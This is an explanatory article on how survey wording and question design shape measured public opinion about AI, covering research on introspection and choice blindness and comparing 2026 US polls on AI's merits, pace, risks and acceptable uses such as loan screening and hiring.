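# Public Opinion on AI Deployment and the Reasons People Give for Accepting or Rejecting It

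## How people arrive at survey answers and at reasons for them

Public opinion on AI deployment is what people think about using AI systems for real tasks, such as reading medical scans or marking essays. Researchers use polls, interviews and experiments, most of them in the United States, to study which uses people accept and why. It is much harder to find out why people accept a use than whether they accept it.

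Suppose a polling firm phones a woman and asks whether banks should let an AI system screen loan applications. She says no, and when the interviewer asks why, she answers that a computer could be biased against people like her. The firm now has a judgment of acceptability (whether a use of AI is all right, regardless of whether she would use it herself) and a stated reason (her explanation for that judgment). Decades of research on surveys and self-knowledge give reason to doubt that she opposes AI screening because she fears bias, and some reason to doubt that she had any opinion on the matter before the call.

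### From the question to the answer

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe answering an attitude question as four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, forms a judgment from them, and fits that judgment to the available options.

Chance can affect the answer at each step. To interpret the loan question, the woman has to decide what "screen" means. She may picture a program that sorts out incomplete forms, or one that turns people down. If she has no idea what it means, she may take one from the preceding questions. Tourangeau and Rasinski showed this with the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. Among people who had just answered a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% favored the bill, compared with 12.5% of those who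 had answered neutral questions. The first group had apparently taken it for an anti-inflation measure. When the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire, only 8.8% favored the bill. In a replication on another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made the issue clear.

Respondents recall a sample of their relevant beliefs, which over-represents those that come to mind most easily. To reach a judgment, they decide how far each belief counts for or against, give it a weight, and combine the results, perhaps by averaging. Someone with a settled view can just recall it. Respondents then fit their judgment to the options offered, so someone whose answer is "only if a person checks the refusals" may not find that option and choose "no" instead. They may also adjust their answers to agree with something they said earlier, or to sound better to the interviewer.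 The order of the options can also change answers, and Krosnick and Alwin (1987) call these changes response-order effects.

The four steps make answering sound more diligent than it usually is, because people often settle for the first acceptable answer. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) still finds the steps useful but supplements them with work on motivation and on the interview as a social exchange.

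Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people have no ready-made opinion at the level of detail that survey questions require. Instead, they have a mix of "considerations", meaning any reasons for favoring one side of an issue over the other. The theory has three axioms: most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, they answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment, and salience is partly a matter of chance but favors things they have thought about recently.

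Suppose, adapting an example from Zaller and Feldman, that 80% of the considerations in the woman's head count against AI loan screening and 20% count in favor. If she draws one consideration at random and answers from it, she will say no 80% of the time, and she will give the same answer in two separate interviews with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If she draws three and goes with the majority, that probability rises to about 0.81. So she has a lasting leaning but will still contradict herself fairly often, though less often if she has given the subject more thought.

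People often give different answers to the same survey question. Zaller and Feldman report that in American interviews six months apart, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer to the same policy question, when about 30% would have done so by chance. One teacher emphatically wanted more government spending in May, because of a crisis in education, and wanted cuts in June, because government was too big. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. Question order can also change the answers of a whole sample. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters when that question came first, but 73% said so when the interviewer had first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters.

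An older view holds that people have fixed attitudes and attributes the same instability to vague questions that measure them badly. To find out what people were thinking, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 pilot survey in which half the respondents said what had gone through their minds just after answering, and the other half said what the key phrases of the question brought to mind before answering. In the second group, roughly 75% voiced some conflicting thoughts on each issue, which fits their theory. They also predicted that stopping to think would make answers steadier from one month to the next, but it did not, and the answers of less informed respondents became, if anything, less steady. That result is hard to interpret because only one half of the sample heard an explicit "no interest" option. But Zaller and Feldman also cite a series of experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson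 in which asking people to spell out their reasons made their reported attitudes less reliable. Asking people for their reasons before asking for their opinion may therefore change the opinion a pollster is trying to measure.

Not everyone is so easily moved. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) changed the framing of questions on four issues and shifted support on two. In a later essay looking back on his work, he allowed for attitudes that are harder to shape, which his earlier model had overlooked. On a rival account, people keep an overall judgment, update it as they receive new information, and then forget the information. Zaller and Feldman knew of no evidence that people form opinions about policies this way, as opposed to opinions about persons. Where people do, the reasons they give later may not be the ones that formed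 their judgment.

### Reasons that come after the answer

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never cited the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

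Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked what caused their response, they report what would plausibly have caused it rather than recalling the actual cause. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence someone. The readers' reports correlated .94 with the facts' real effects on their ratings of the applicant's intelligence, but −.31 with the effects on how much they liked her. The people who never saw the file were about as accurate in both cases, so there is little reason to think the readers were reporting something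 only they could observe.

The evidence is limited. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they admit that their own predictions were no better than their subjects'. The correlations compare group averages over just five facts, so they are weak evidence of how well any single reader knew her own reasons. Still, the same difficulty applies to the loan case. Anyone could guess that bias is a reason to oppose AI screening. It may well be the woman's reason, but her answer alone can't show that, because she could say the same thing if it were not.

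*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on "choice blindness," in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other face and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* summarizes comparisons of the explanations, which found no significant difference in certainty, emotionality and similar markers between the reasons participants gave for their real choices and the reasons they gave for the swapped ones.

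Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. They asked 160 people in a park in Sweden to rate statements from 1 to 9, for example that government surveillance of e-mail ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting terrorism. The experimenters then used a glued slip of paper to reverse two of the statements, left the ratings in place, and asked participants to explain their answers. About 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. People with stronger views noticed more often, but even for ratings at the ends of the scale, about a third of the reversals went unnoticed.

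The first answers were probably not empty. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that the vast majority of participants, including those who had missed a swap, could still give a rating consistent with their original choice. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a large online version before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Participants did not object to 55% of the reversals, but even then they were less confident in the reversed answers, and the experiment produced no significant change in how they meant to vote. Detection also depends heavily on procedure. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that US participants corrected 12% of reversals in one experiment and 41% in another. These results support a narrower conclusion than the headline figures suggest, but people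 can still argue fluently and sincerely for positions they did not take, so such arguments are poor evidence of how people came to their positions.

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and find reasons afterward. In one of his examples, a brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately say it was wrong and then look for reasons. They cite inbreeding or emotional damage, notice that the story rules out both, and still say it was wrong. Haidt says people reason like lawyers building a case, though they think of themselves as judges. He also applies the theory to survey research, noting that opponents of abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, but that this correlation does not show that the belief produced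 the opposition, since the opposition may have produced the belief. Similarly, if a survey finds that people who reject an AI system also expect it to be biased, they may expect bias because they already reject the system.

Haidt offers the theory as a plausible alternative to the standard view, not as an established fact. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* points out that the study behind it was unpublished and used undergraduates, and that its designers expected ordinary deliberation on one of their stories, about a man who must steal a drug to save his wife. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* records a doubt that people ever believe the incest was harmless; if they don't, their appeals to harm may be honest. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, replies that reasoning can sometimes interrupt an automatic judgment, and that automatic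 judgments may stem from earlier moral thinking. Loan screening is not taboo, and it seems closer to the stolen drug story than to the incest story about Julie and Mark. Some uses of AI, such as imitating a dead relative, may be closer to the incest story.

### When people report their reasons accurately

Nisbett and Wilson held that people correctly report what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and is the kind of thing they would expect to influence them, which is why the readers' reports about intelligence were so accurate. Asking immediately helps, before memory fades and people turn to stock explanations. People misreport the influence of order, position, surrounding context and things that did not happen.

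More recent work has found introspection to be more accurate. In the five studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people chose between options that differed on several attributes, such as homes for rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers inferred the actual process from the pattern of choices. Accuracy varied widely from person to person, but participants were often highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. These results contradict the earlier findings less than they seem to, because attributes on display are both noticeable and plausible as causes, whereas a one-line question about loans displays no attributes.

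A stated reason deserves more trust when it names a feature that the question described, and less when the wording, the preceding question or party loyalty might have influenced the answer, since few people will think to cite those. Even a reason that did not affect the judgment shows which arguments the person considers respectable, and those are the arguments that banks and legislators will hear.

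### What each kind of study can show

The first thing to know about a poll is whom it represents. A probability sample is picked at random from the whole population, so the pollster can estimate how far chance could have thrown the result off. For a simple random sample of 1,000, that is about three percentage points either way. An opt-in panel is made up of people who signed themselves up to take surveys. The pollster can weight their answers to match the population on age or education, but has to assume that they otherwise resemble everyone else. That assumption is questionable for polls about AI, since people who fill in online surveys may well be more comfortable with software than people who do not. Even a perfect sample does not remove the effects of wording, and would have given either 37% or 73% on the question about communist reporters with equal precision.

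Free-text questions let respondents give reasons in their own words, which researchers then sort into categories. This avoids suggesting reasons to people, but it also undercounts them, because someone who writes only "bias" may care about privacy as well. The sorting is also imperfect. In Zaller and Feldman's data, coders differed on 10% to 15% of cases. An interviewer can go further and ask what the person means, or whether she would still object if a bank officer made the final decision. The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed 28 people about equality in this way and found that, given the chance to talk, they qualified and retracted much of what a fixed-choice question would have recorded. Interviews with 28 people can show the range of reasons people give, but not how common each one is. In a deliberative workshop, participants read briefings, question experts and argue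 with one another for hours or days. Workshops show what people might come to think under those conditions and with those materials, but by the end the participants no longer resemble the wider public.

Researchers cannot establish what caused a judgment with any of these designs, because that requires varying something. In a split-sample experiment, random halves of the sample get different wordings or texts, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the wording or text. The experiment on communist reporters used this design. The comparison is valid even in an opt-in panel, though strictly only for the people in it.

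A conjoint experiment varies several features of a described case at once. One respondent might read about an AI system that screens small loans, explains its refusals and has an officer review them, while another reads about a system that screens mortgages with no explanation or review. Because the features vary independently, the effect of review is the share of people who accept cases with it minus the share who accept cases without it, averaged over the other features. If those shares were 60% and 45%, review would raise acceptance by 15 points. Respondents don't have to work out what influenced them, so the method is a good check on stated reasons: people who say that review matters most to them should respond to it most. The method only measures the effects of features the researcher included, and respondents judge described cases rather than real ones.

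### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Surveys about AI ask at least four different things, and reports of them often slide from one to another:

- whether anyone should develop a given system;
- whether a given use of it is acceptable;
- whether the respondent would use it;
- whether the government should regulate it.

The woman on the phone could answer these questions in almost any combination. She might accept a bank building and testing a screening system but object to the system deciding real cases. She might object and still apply to that bank because it has the lowest rate. ("Use" is ambiguous for loans, since the bank uses the system and the applicant is subject to it.) She might find the system acceptable and want strict rules for it, or find it acceptable only because she assumes such rules exist.

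In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about AI, how they feel about it and what they do, and warn that none of these translates directly into another. Their database contains about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, the vast majority of which concern what people think. Whether a person expects AI to arrive regardless is a separate matter, but it may affect her other answers, either because she comes to mind AI less if she cannot avoid it (rationalization) or because she pushes back against the pressure (reactance).

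## Overall opinion of AI in polls and how question wording changes it

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, but the gap depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In polls from 2026, the negative share ranges from 39% to 57% and the positive share from 9% to 42%. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much within a few months, so most of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions.

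Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five of these polls, all with probability samples of US adults. Each pollster asked for an overall opinion of AI, but no two asked the same question. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), respondents said whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), they said whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll from March, they chose between more good and more harm in their day-to-day lives. Interviewers offered no middle answer, though 11% gave no opinion. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence*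 (2026) used a five-point scale for AI's impact on the country over the next ten years, with "equal" at its center. The polling firm Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society, also with no middle answer, in a poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Poll (2026) | What people judged | Negative | Middle | Positive | No opinion | Negative ÷ positive |
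|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Their feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% | 1% | 5.8 |
| Gallup, May | Harm and good to society | 39% | 52% | 9% | – | 4.3 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 8% | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm and good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% | 11% | 1.6 |
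| ABC News and Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% | 1% | 1.4 |

Pew's ratio is sensitive to small changes because its denominator is only 9. One more point of excitement would lower it from 5.8 to 5.2, and one point less would raise it to 6.5, so the difference between Pew and Gallup means little. The fall from 5.8 to 1.4 is much too large to explain that way.

### What a middle answer does

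The Quinnipiac and Gallup questions are the closest pair, since both have people weigh harm against good. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 55% chose harm, 34% chose good and 11% had no opinion. Gallup offered one, and 39% chose harm, 9% chose good and 52% took the middle. If the two samples held the same opinions, the middle answer drew a net 16 points from harm, 25 from good and 11 from people who would otherwise have had no opinion. That is 29% of those who would have chosen harm and 74% of those who would have chosen good. If it had drawn from both sides at the same rate, Gallup would have found about 30% for harm and 18% for good, and the ratio of harm to good would have stayed at 1.6.

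That sum is only an illustration. The polls also differ in other ways: one question mentions daily life and the other mentions society, one poll used interviewers and the other a web form, and they were conducted two months apart. Only a split-sample experiment could measure the effect properly.

Still, there is good reason to expect a middle answer to draw more people from the favorable side than from the unfavorable side. Favorable views of AI tend to be mild, which makes a middle answer easy to accept, while unfavorable views are often strong. In the Ipsos poll, 17% of people called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

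Many people are also both excited and concerned about AI. Quinnipiac University asked about the two feelings in separate questions, and 35% of people were at least somewhat excited while 80% were at least somewhat concerned. Only 20% were unconcerned or gave no answer, so at least 15% of all adults, and more than two in five of the excited, must have been concerned as well. To answer Pew's question, these people have to weigh the two feelings against each other, and those who can't say which is stronger end up in the 37% who gave the middle answer. This fits well with Zaller and Feldman's account of people carrying opposing considerations. A middle answer lets respondents report the mixture, but if they are forced to choose a side, they report whichever feeling is stronger at that moment.

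The two formats measure different things, so neither gives the true figure. The 9% in Pew's and Gallup's polls is a fair estimate of how many Americans clearly favor AI, but a poor estimate of how many see any good in it or would favor it if they had to vote.

The share of people who say they are "concerned" about AI depends on how a poll asks. YouGov (2026) let members of its opt-in panel tick every feeling they had about advances in AI, and 47% ticked "concerned", behind "cautious" at 54%. When Quinnipiac interviewers asked people directly about concern, 80% said they were concerned. People skim a list and tick what stands out, but they have to answer a direct question, and two of the four answers Quinnipiac offered were degrees of concern.

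Roser's title is a little too strong, because when Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for the respondent personally, 50% said good and 49% said bad. Quinnipiac also asked respondents about their own day-to-day lives, and they chose harm by 55% to 34%, so the Ipsos result doesn't establish that people think AI is bad for everyone else but fine for them. Perhaps people think of different things when asked about "harm" than when asked what is "bad for you". The finding that negative views outnumber positive ones is more secure for AI's effect on society than for its effect on the person answering.

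### Whether opinion has soured

Roser also notes that when Pew Research Center first asked its question in 2021, concern outweighed excitement by about two to one, compared with more than five to one now. The wording changed in the meantime. In 2021, respondents read a short definition that gave recognizing speech and pictures as examples, then answered a question about "artificial intelligence computer programs". In later waves, they read only "artificial intelligence (AI)". A program that recognizes pictures sounds fairly harmless, so the new wording might have alarmed people more and made their answers more negative.

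The new wording was not the main reason concern rose. When Pew Research Center first used it in December 2022, 38% of respondents were more concerned than excited and 15% were more excited than concerned, compared with 37% and 18% the year before. The concerned share then rose to 52% by the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the wording stayed the same. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every wave since.

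By Pew's measure, opinion of AI worsened only once, in early 2023, but other pollsters found a second downturn much more recently. At Gallup, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. At Quinnipiac, it rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share of Quinnipiac respondents choosing "more good" fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell by seven points. The rise in negative answers may therefore have come more from people who previously had no opinion than from people who changed their minds. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found little change by September, with 53% choosing "more harm" and 34% "more good".

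*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (Rutgers University, 2026) found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46% in August 2026, about the same as in late 2024.

These trends are compatible. Someone might have been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023, but continued to expect about as much good as harm from it until the past year, when they decided it would do more harm. Gallup would record a change in that person's answers, and Pew would not. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has asked the same people all these questions over the whole period. Still, a headline about Americans turning against AI should specify which poll question it is based on.

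In the Annenberg poll, 1,241 respondents answered twice, about four months apart. Their two answers on AI's expected impact on the country correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The first answer therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the variation in the second (0.64 squared is 0.41). People aren't making these opinions up on the spot, though their views can still change. The negative share for the whole sample went from 42% to 39%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The survey could detect a real shift, since opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months.

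### Slower, but not stopped

Poll results on the pace of AI are more consistent than those on its overall merits. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, found that 63% said too quickly, 19% about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In late September, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that 64% said too quickly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In the same poll, 27% said about right and 8% too slow, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

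Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers, so it probably had no "not sure" option. Its "about right" share is eight points higher than Pew's and its "too slow" share six points higher, but "too quickly" differs by only one point. This suggests that people without much of an opinion say the pace is fine when they cannot say they don't know. But the polls were seven months apart, with much alarming news about AI in between, and if opinion had shifted toward "too quickly" by September, the comparison would understate the effect of omitting "not sure".

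Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports similar figures for registered voters, although Fox asked about the use of AI and AP-NORC asked about its development. About 60% thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, 30% thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow.

The highest share saying AI is moving too fast, 71%, comes from a May Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov (2026) uses an opt-in panel for these polls. If the panel's volunteers are unusually comfortable with software, that figure should be low, yet it is seven or eight points higher than in the probability polls. On jobs, however, YouGov's figure is lower than the others. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 70% at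 Quinnipiac, 71% at Pew and 79% at Gallup. The questions differ too (Pew's covers twenty years and Gallup's ten), so it is hard to say how much of either gap comes from the sample. But there is no sign of a consistent bias that a reader could subtract.

Roser excluded opt-in polls and gives an example of how they can go wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel. Careless or joking respondents can badly distort an estimate of a rare opinion, but they matter less for a view that two-thirds of people hold. The YouGov figures on pace and jobs are more reliable than that example might suggest, but a five-point difference between an opt-in poll and a probability poll isn't worth explaining.

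Views on how fast AI should develop depend more on the question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from its September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac asked people the same month to choose among four policies for AI companies, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults favored halting development immediately until someone proves it safe.

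The share of people who want to stop AI therefore seems to be either 30% or about 65%, depending on the question. These figures are compatible because people who would prefer a slowdown may well support a pause as better than nothing when it is the only proposal offered. If opinion was the same in both surveys, about three-quarters of those who prefer a slowdown would have to do this to turn 30% into 65%. The single-proposal question measures how many people would accept a pause, while the four-way question measures how many prefer it to the other options. A campaigner and a lobbyist could each accurately quote the figure that suits them, but only the four-way question can support CBS's conclusion.

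Answers are also hard to interpret when each option combines a pace of development with a reason for it. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters who think care is the best way to stay ahead of China could not express both views, and the word "careful" makes the first option more appealing. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is a fairer test of how much speed people will give up because it states the tradeoff. In that poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not.

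### Being concerned about extinction and expecting it

Quinnipiac's September poll asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were either very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%). Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

It is reasonable to infer that people who are concerned about this outcome believe there is a risk of it, but the question doesn't show that they believe it will happen. A homeowner can be very concerned about fire without expecting one. The worse an outcome is, the less likely it has to be for concern to be sensible, and few outcomes are worse than this one. The words "could potentially" make it even easier to agree, since people who put the chance at one in a hundred can truthfully say yes.

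The number is much smaller when the question is about the size of the risk. In the Ipsos poll, taken a couple of weeks after Quinnipiac published its results, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. That is a remarkable share, but it was the lowest figure among the dangers ABC News lists, well below the 73% who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and the 65% who saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing.

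Some evidence separates worry from expectation less clearly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which drew its American respondents from commercial survey panels and balanced them against the census. In its 2023 supplement, 51.5% were concerned that AI might end the human race, and 47.9% agreed that AI "is likely to cause human extinction". If concern mostly reflected small chances of a terrible outcome, the second figure should have been far lower. But 57.2% also agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. Since the two agreement figures add up to 105%, at least one person in twenty agreed with both statements, and the true overlap could be much larger. Some of these respondents may have thought that people will be able to control AI but won't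 do so, though it seems more likely that some agreed with the statements without much thought.

Asking about one danger at a time also hides how people rank it against others. For a 2019 report, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans to estimate the likelihood of 15 global risks. Harmful consequences of AI received an average likelihood of 45%, level with synthetic biology and below the other thirteen (Centre for the Governance of AI, *Appendix C*). That was years before ChatGPT, and the ranking has probably changed. Asking people to compare dangers still shows which one worries them more, as in Quinnipiac's own poll. When people had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it.

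### Experiments on the words themselves

Comparing polls from different firms always leaves some doubt about how much the wording contributes. Zhang and Dafoe removed that doubt by running several split-sample experiments, and in some of them the wording made little difference. They gave random groups a statement that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" require careful management, and agreement was about the same in all three. In another experiment, they asked whether automation and AI would create or destroy more jobs, and gave people either no time frame or one of 10, 20 or 50 years. The time frame had no detectable effect on the answers.

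Still, people picture different things when they hear different words. In a third experiment, random groups saw one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and picked out the applications that use it. The term changed the answers for nine applications out of ten, from Google Search to industrial robots, but not for social robots. These differences hardly matter for a bland statement, such as one calling for careful management, because nearly everybody agrees with it anyway. The term should matter more when a question divides people, or when the wording shifts from familiar software to something more powerful. As a sign of this, Zhang and Dafoe found that the same people supported developing "high-level machine intelligence" less than developing AI, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

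The AIMS survey is the better source on policy questions. In 2023 it repeated a YouGov question on a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, which included arguments for the pause, and 69.1% were in favor. Anthis and colleagues also wrote a version from the critics' point of view, and support for the pause was 65.9%. That three-point difference is small for a complete change of argument. But if the same respondents answered both versions, some may have given the same answer to be consistent.

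Reversing the statement people were asked to agree with had a larger effect. The Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead. These figures add up to 108%, probably because of agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

Suppose *s*% of people really support the regulation, *o*% really oppose it, and *a*% would agree with either statement. Then *s* + *a* = 71 and *o* + *a* = 37. If these groups include everyone, *a* is 8, so real support is 63% and real opposition is 29%. If another 10% of people would agree with neither statement, *a* is 18, and real support falls to 53% and opposition to 19%. So the 71% is too high, perhaps by a lot. But if agreement bias inflates both versions equally, supporters outnumber opponents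 by 34 points whatever *a* is, because subtracting the second equation from the first gives *s* − *o* = 34.

That matters for questions that were not also asked in a reversed form. In the same survey, 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. Subtracting 8 points would leave a 55% majority, but subtracting 18 would leave only 45%.

Some respondents, though, do not agree with every statement they are given. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that about two-thirds of Americans agreed that AI would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and about two-thirds also agreed with a statement expressing worry that AI would make it too difficult to tell what is human. But only 39.7% agreed that AI would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't, and 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

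Adding detail to a poll question can change support for one option without changing support for the other. The Sentience Institute cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. In a more detailed version of the question, the figures were 72% and 15%, a change that would be missed if only the 72% were reported.

The surrounding questions may affect answers as much as the question itself. AIMS asked about three bans in both its main 2023 survey and its supplement, and each had more support in the supplement. Support for banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI with a capacity for feelings such as happiness and suffering, was 61.5% in the main survey and 69.5% in the supplement. The supplement dealt more with risks to humans, so its respondents may have had those risks in mind when they reached the questions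 about bans. Tourangeau and Rasinski found the same kind of effect with the Monetary Control Bill. However, Anthis and colleagues note that the two AIMS surveys took place at slightly different times and that some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Comparisons between countries

These complications are greater in comparisons between countries. Zhang and Dafoe compared their American results with those of Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, which used the same statement about managing AI and robots carefully. In the EU 88% agreed, and in the United States 82%. This gap does not show that Europeans are more cautious, because 12% of Americans answered "don't know" and only 5% of Europeans did. Among people who gave an opinion, agreement was 93% in both places.

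Europeans differed in how strongly they agreed that AI needs careful management. About three-quarters of Swedes and Dutch people "totally" agreed, compared with 40% of Italians and 38% of Maltese. A person can like AI and still want it carefully managed, and the two views may go together in a country that trusts its regulators, so the figures don't show that Swedes dislike AI more.

Surveys usually find more favorable opinion of AI in China and India than in the United States, but the size of the gap can be measured only if everyone gets the same question with the same answer options. In the United States, the positive share in a single year was 9% with one wording and 42% with another. Someone comparing countries using differently worded polls could easily mistake that 33-point difference for a difference between nations.

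### Which findings survive rewording

The most consistent finding is that Americans view AI's effect on society more negatively than positively. This is true whether or not polls offer a middle answer, whether they ask about feelings or forecasts, and whether they are conducted by phone or online. But most Americans give a negative answer in only three of Roser's five polls, and in the other two the figure is 39%. Because these shares vary between polls, it is safer to quote the gap between the two sides than either side's share.

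Strong enthusiasm for AI is rare however pollsters define it: 2% think AI is extremely good for society, 6% are very excited about it, and 8% expect it to have a very positive impact on the country. A clear majority said AI is moving too fast in every 2026 poll that asked, whatever the sample. Support for slowing down is nearly as solid, because it held up in AIMS when the argument was reversed, and supporters outnumbered opponents even after allowing for agreement bias. Support for stopping is not solid, because it drops by half when people can choose a milder option.

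Questions about "AI" in general also cover too much, and rewording them cannot fix this. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, 57% of people expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, and 6% expected a positive impact on personal privacy. Someone who gives one overall opinion has to combine their views on both, and nobody knows how much weight they give each.

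## How acceptance varies with the task, its stakes and human control

People's views of AI depend on what it is used for. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 59% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm for medical advances, compared with 38% for their own day-to-day lives and 32% for education.

The stakes may explain such differences, since people tend to object more when a wrong or unfair result would do more harm to those affected. But high-stakes decisions also tend to be about one particular person, who has to live with any mistake and may want another person to hear the case. A poll that compares parole with parking permits varies all of these factors at once, so it can't show which of them people object to.

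### What Americans would let AI decide

In July 2026, Rutgers University asked 5,154 adults from an opt-in panel about using AI in five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call on any of them without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all. Since 27% of the sample use AI every day, well over half of daily users would not support unsupervised AI loan decisions, even if every supporter were a daily user.

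YouGov got a higher figure in June 2026, when 25% of respondents said they definitely or probably would let AI decide, without human oversight, whether to approve them for a mortgage or loan. The different answer choices probably explain most of the gap. Rutgers respondents could choose to have AI help a person make the decision, while YouGov respondents could only say how willing they were to let AI decide alone. The milder option seems to have drawn away mild supporters, as the middle answer did in Gallup's question about harm and good.

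Among the other tasks YouGov asked about, flying a passenger plane met the most resistance, with 65% saying they definitely would not let AI do it unsupervised. The figure was 57% for both driving the family on the highway and choosing military targets, and 55% for deciding whether to hire the respondent. People therefore rejected AI hiring decisions almost as firmly as they rejected AI choosing military targets, even though hiring doesn't put lives at risk. The most popular tasks were haggling over a major purchase and answering the respondent's calls and messages, but only 28% would let AI do either.

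The questions to workers come closest to varying only the stakes, because the workplace stays the same while the consequences grow. Among American workers, 31% definitely would not let AI assign their daily tasks and set their schedule, 42% would not let it evaluate their performance, 49% would not let it decide on a raise or promotion, and 61% would not let it decide on layoffs. Stakes may not fully explain the 30-point difference between scheduling and layoffs, since people may also think layoffs require more judgment.

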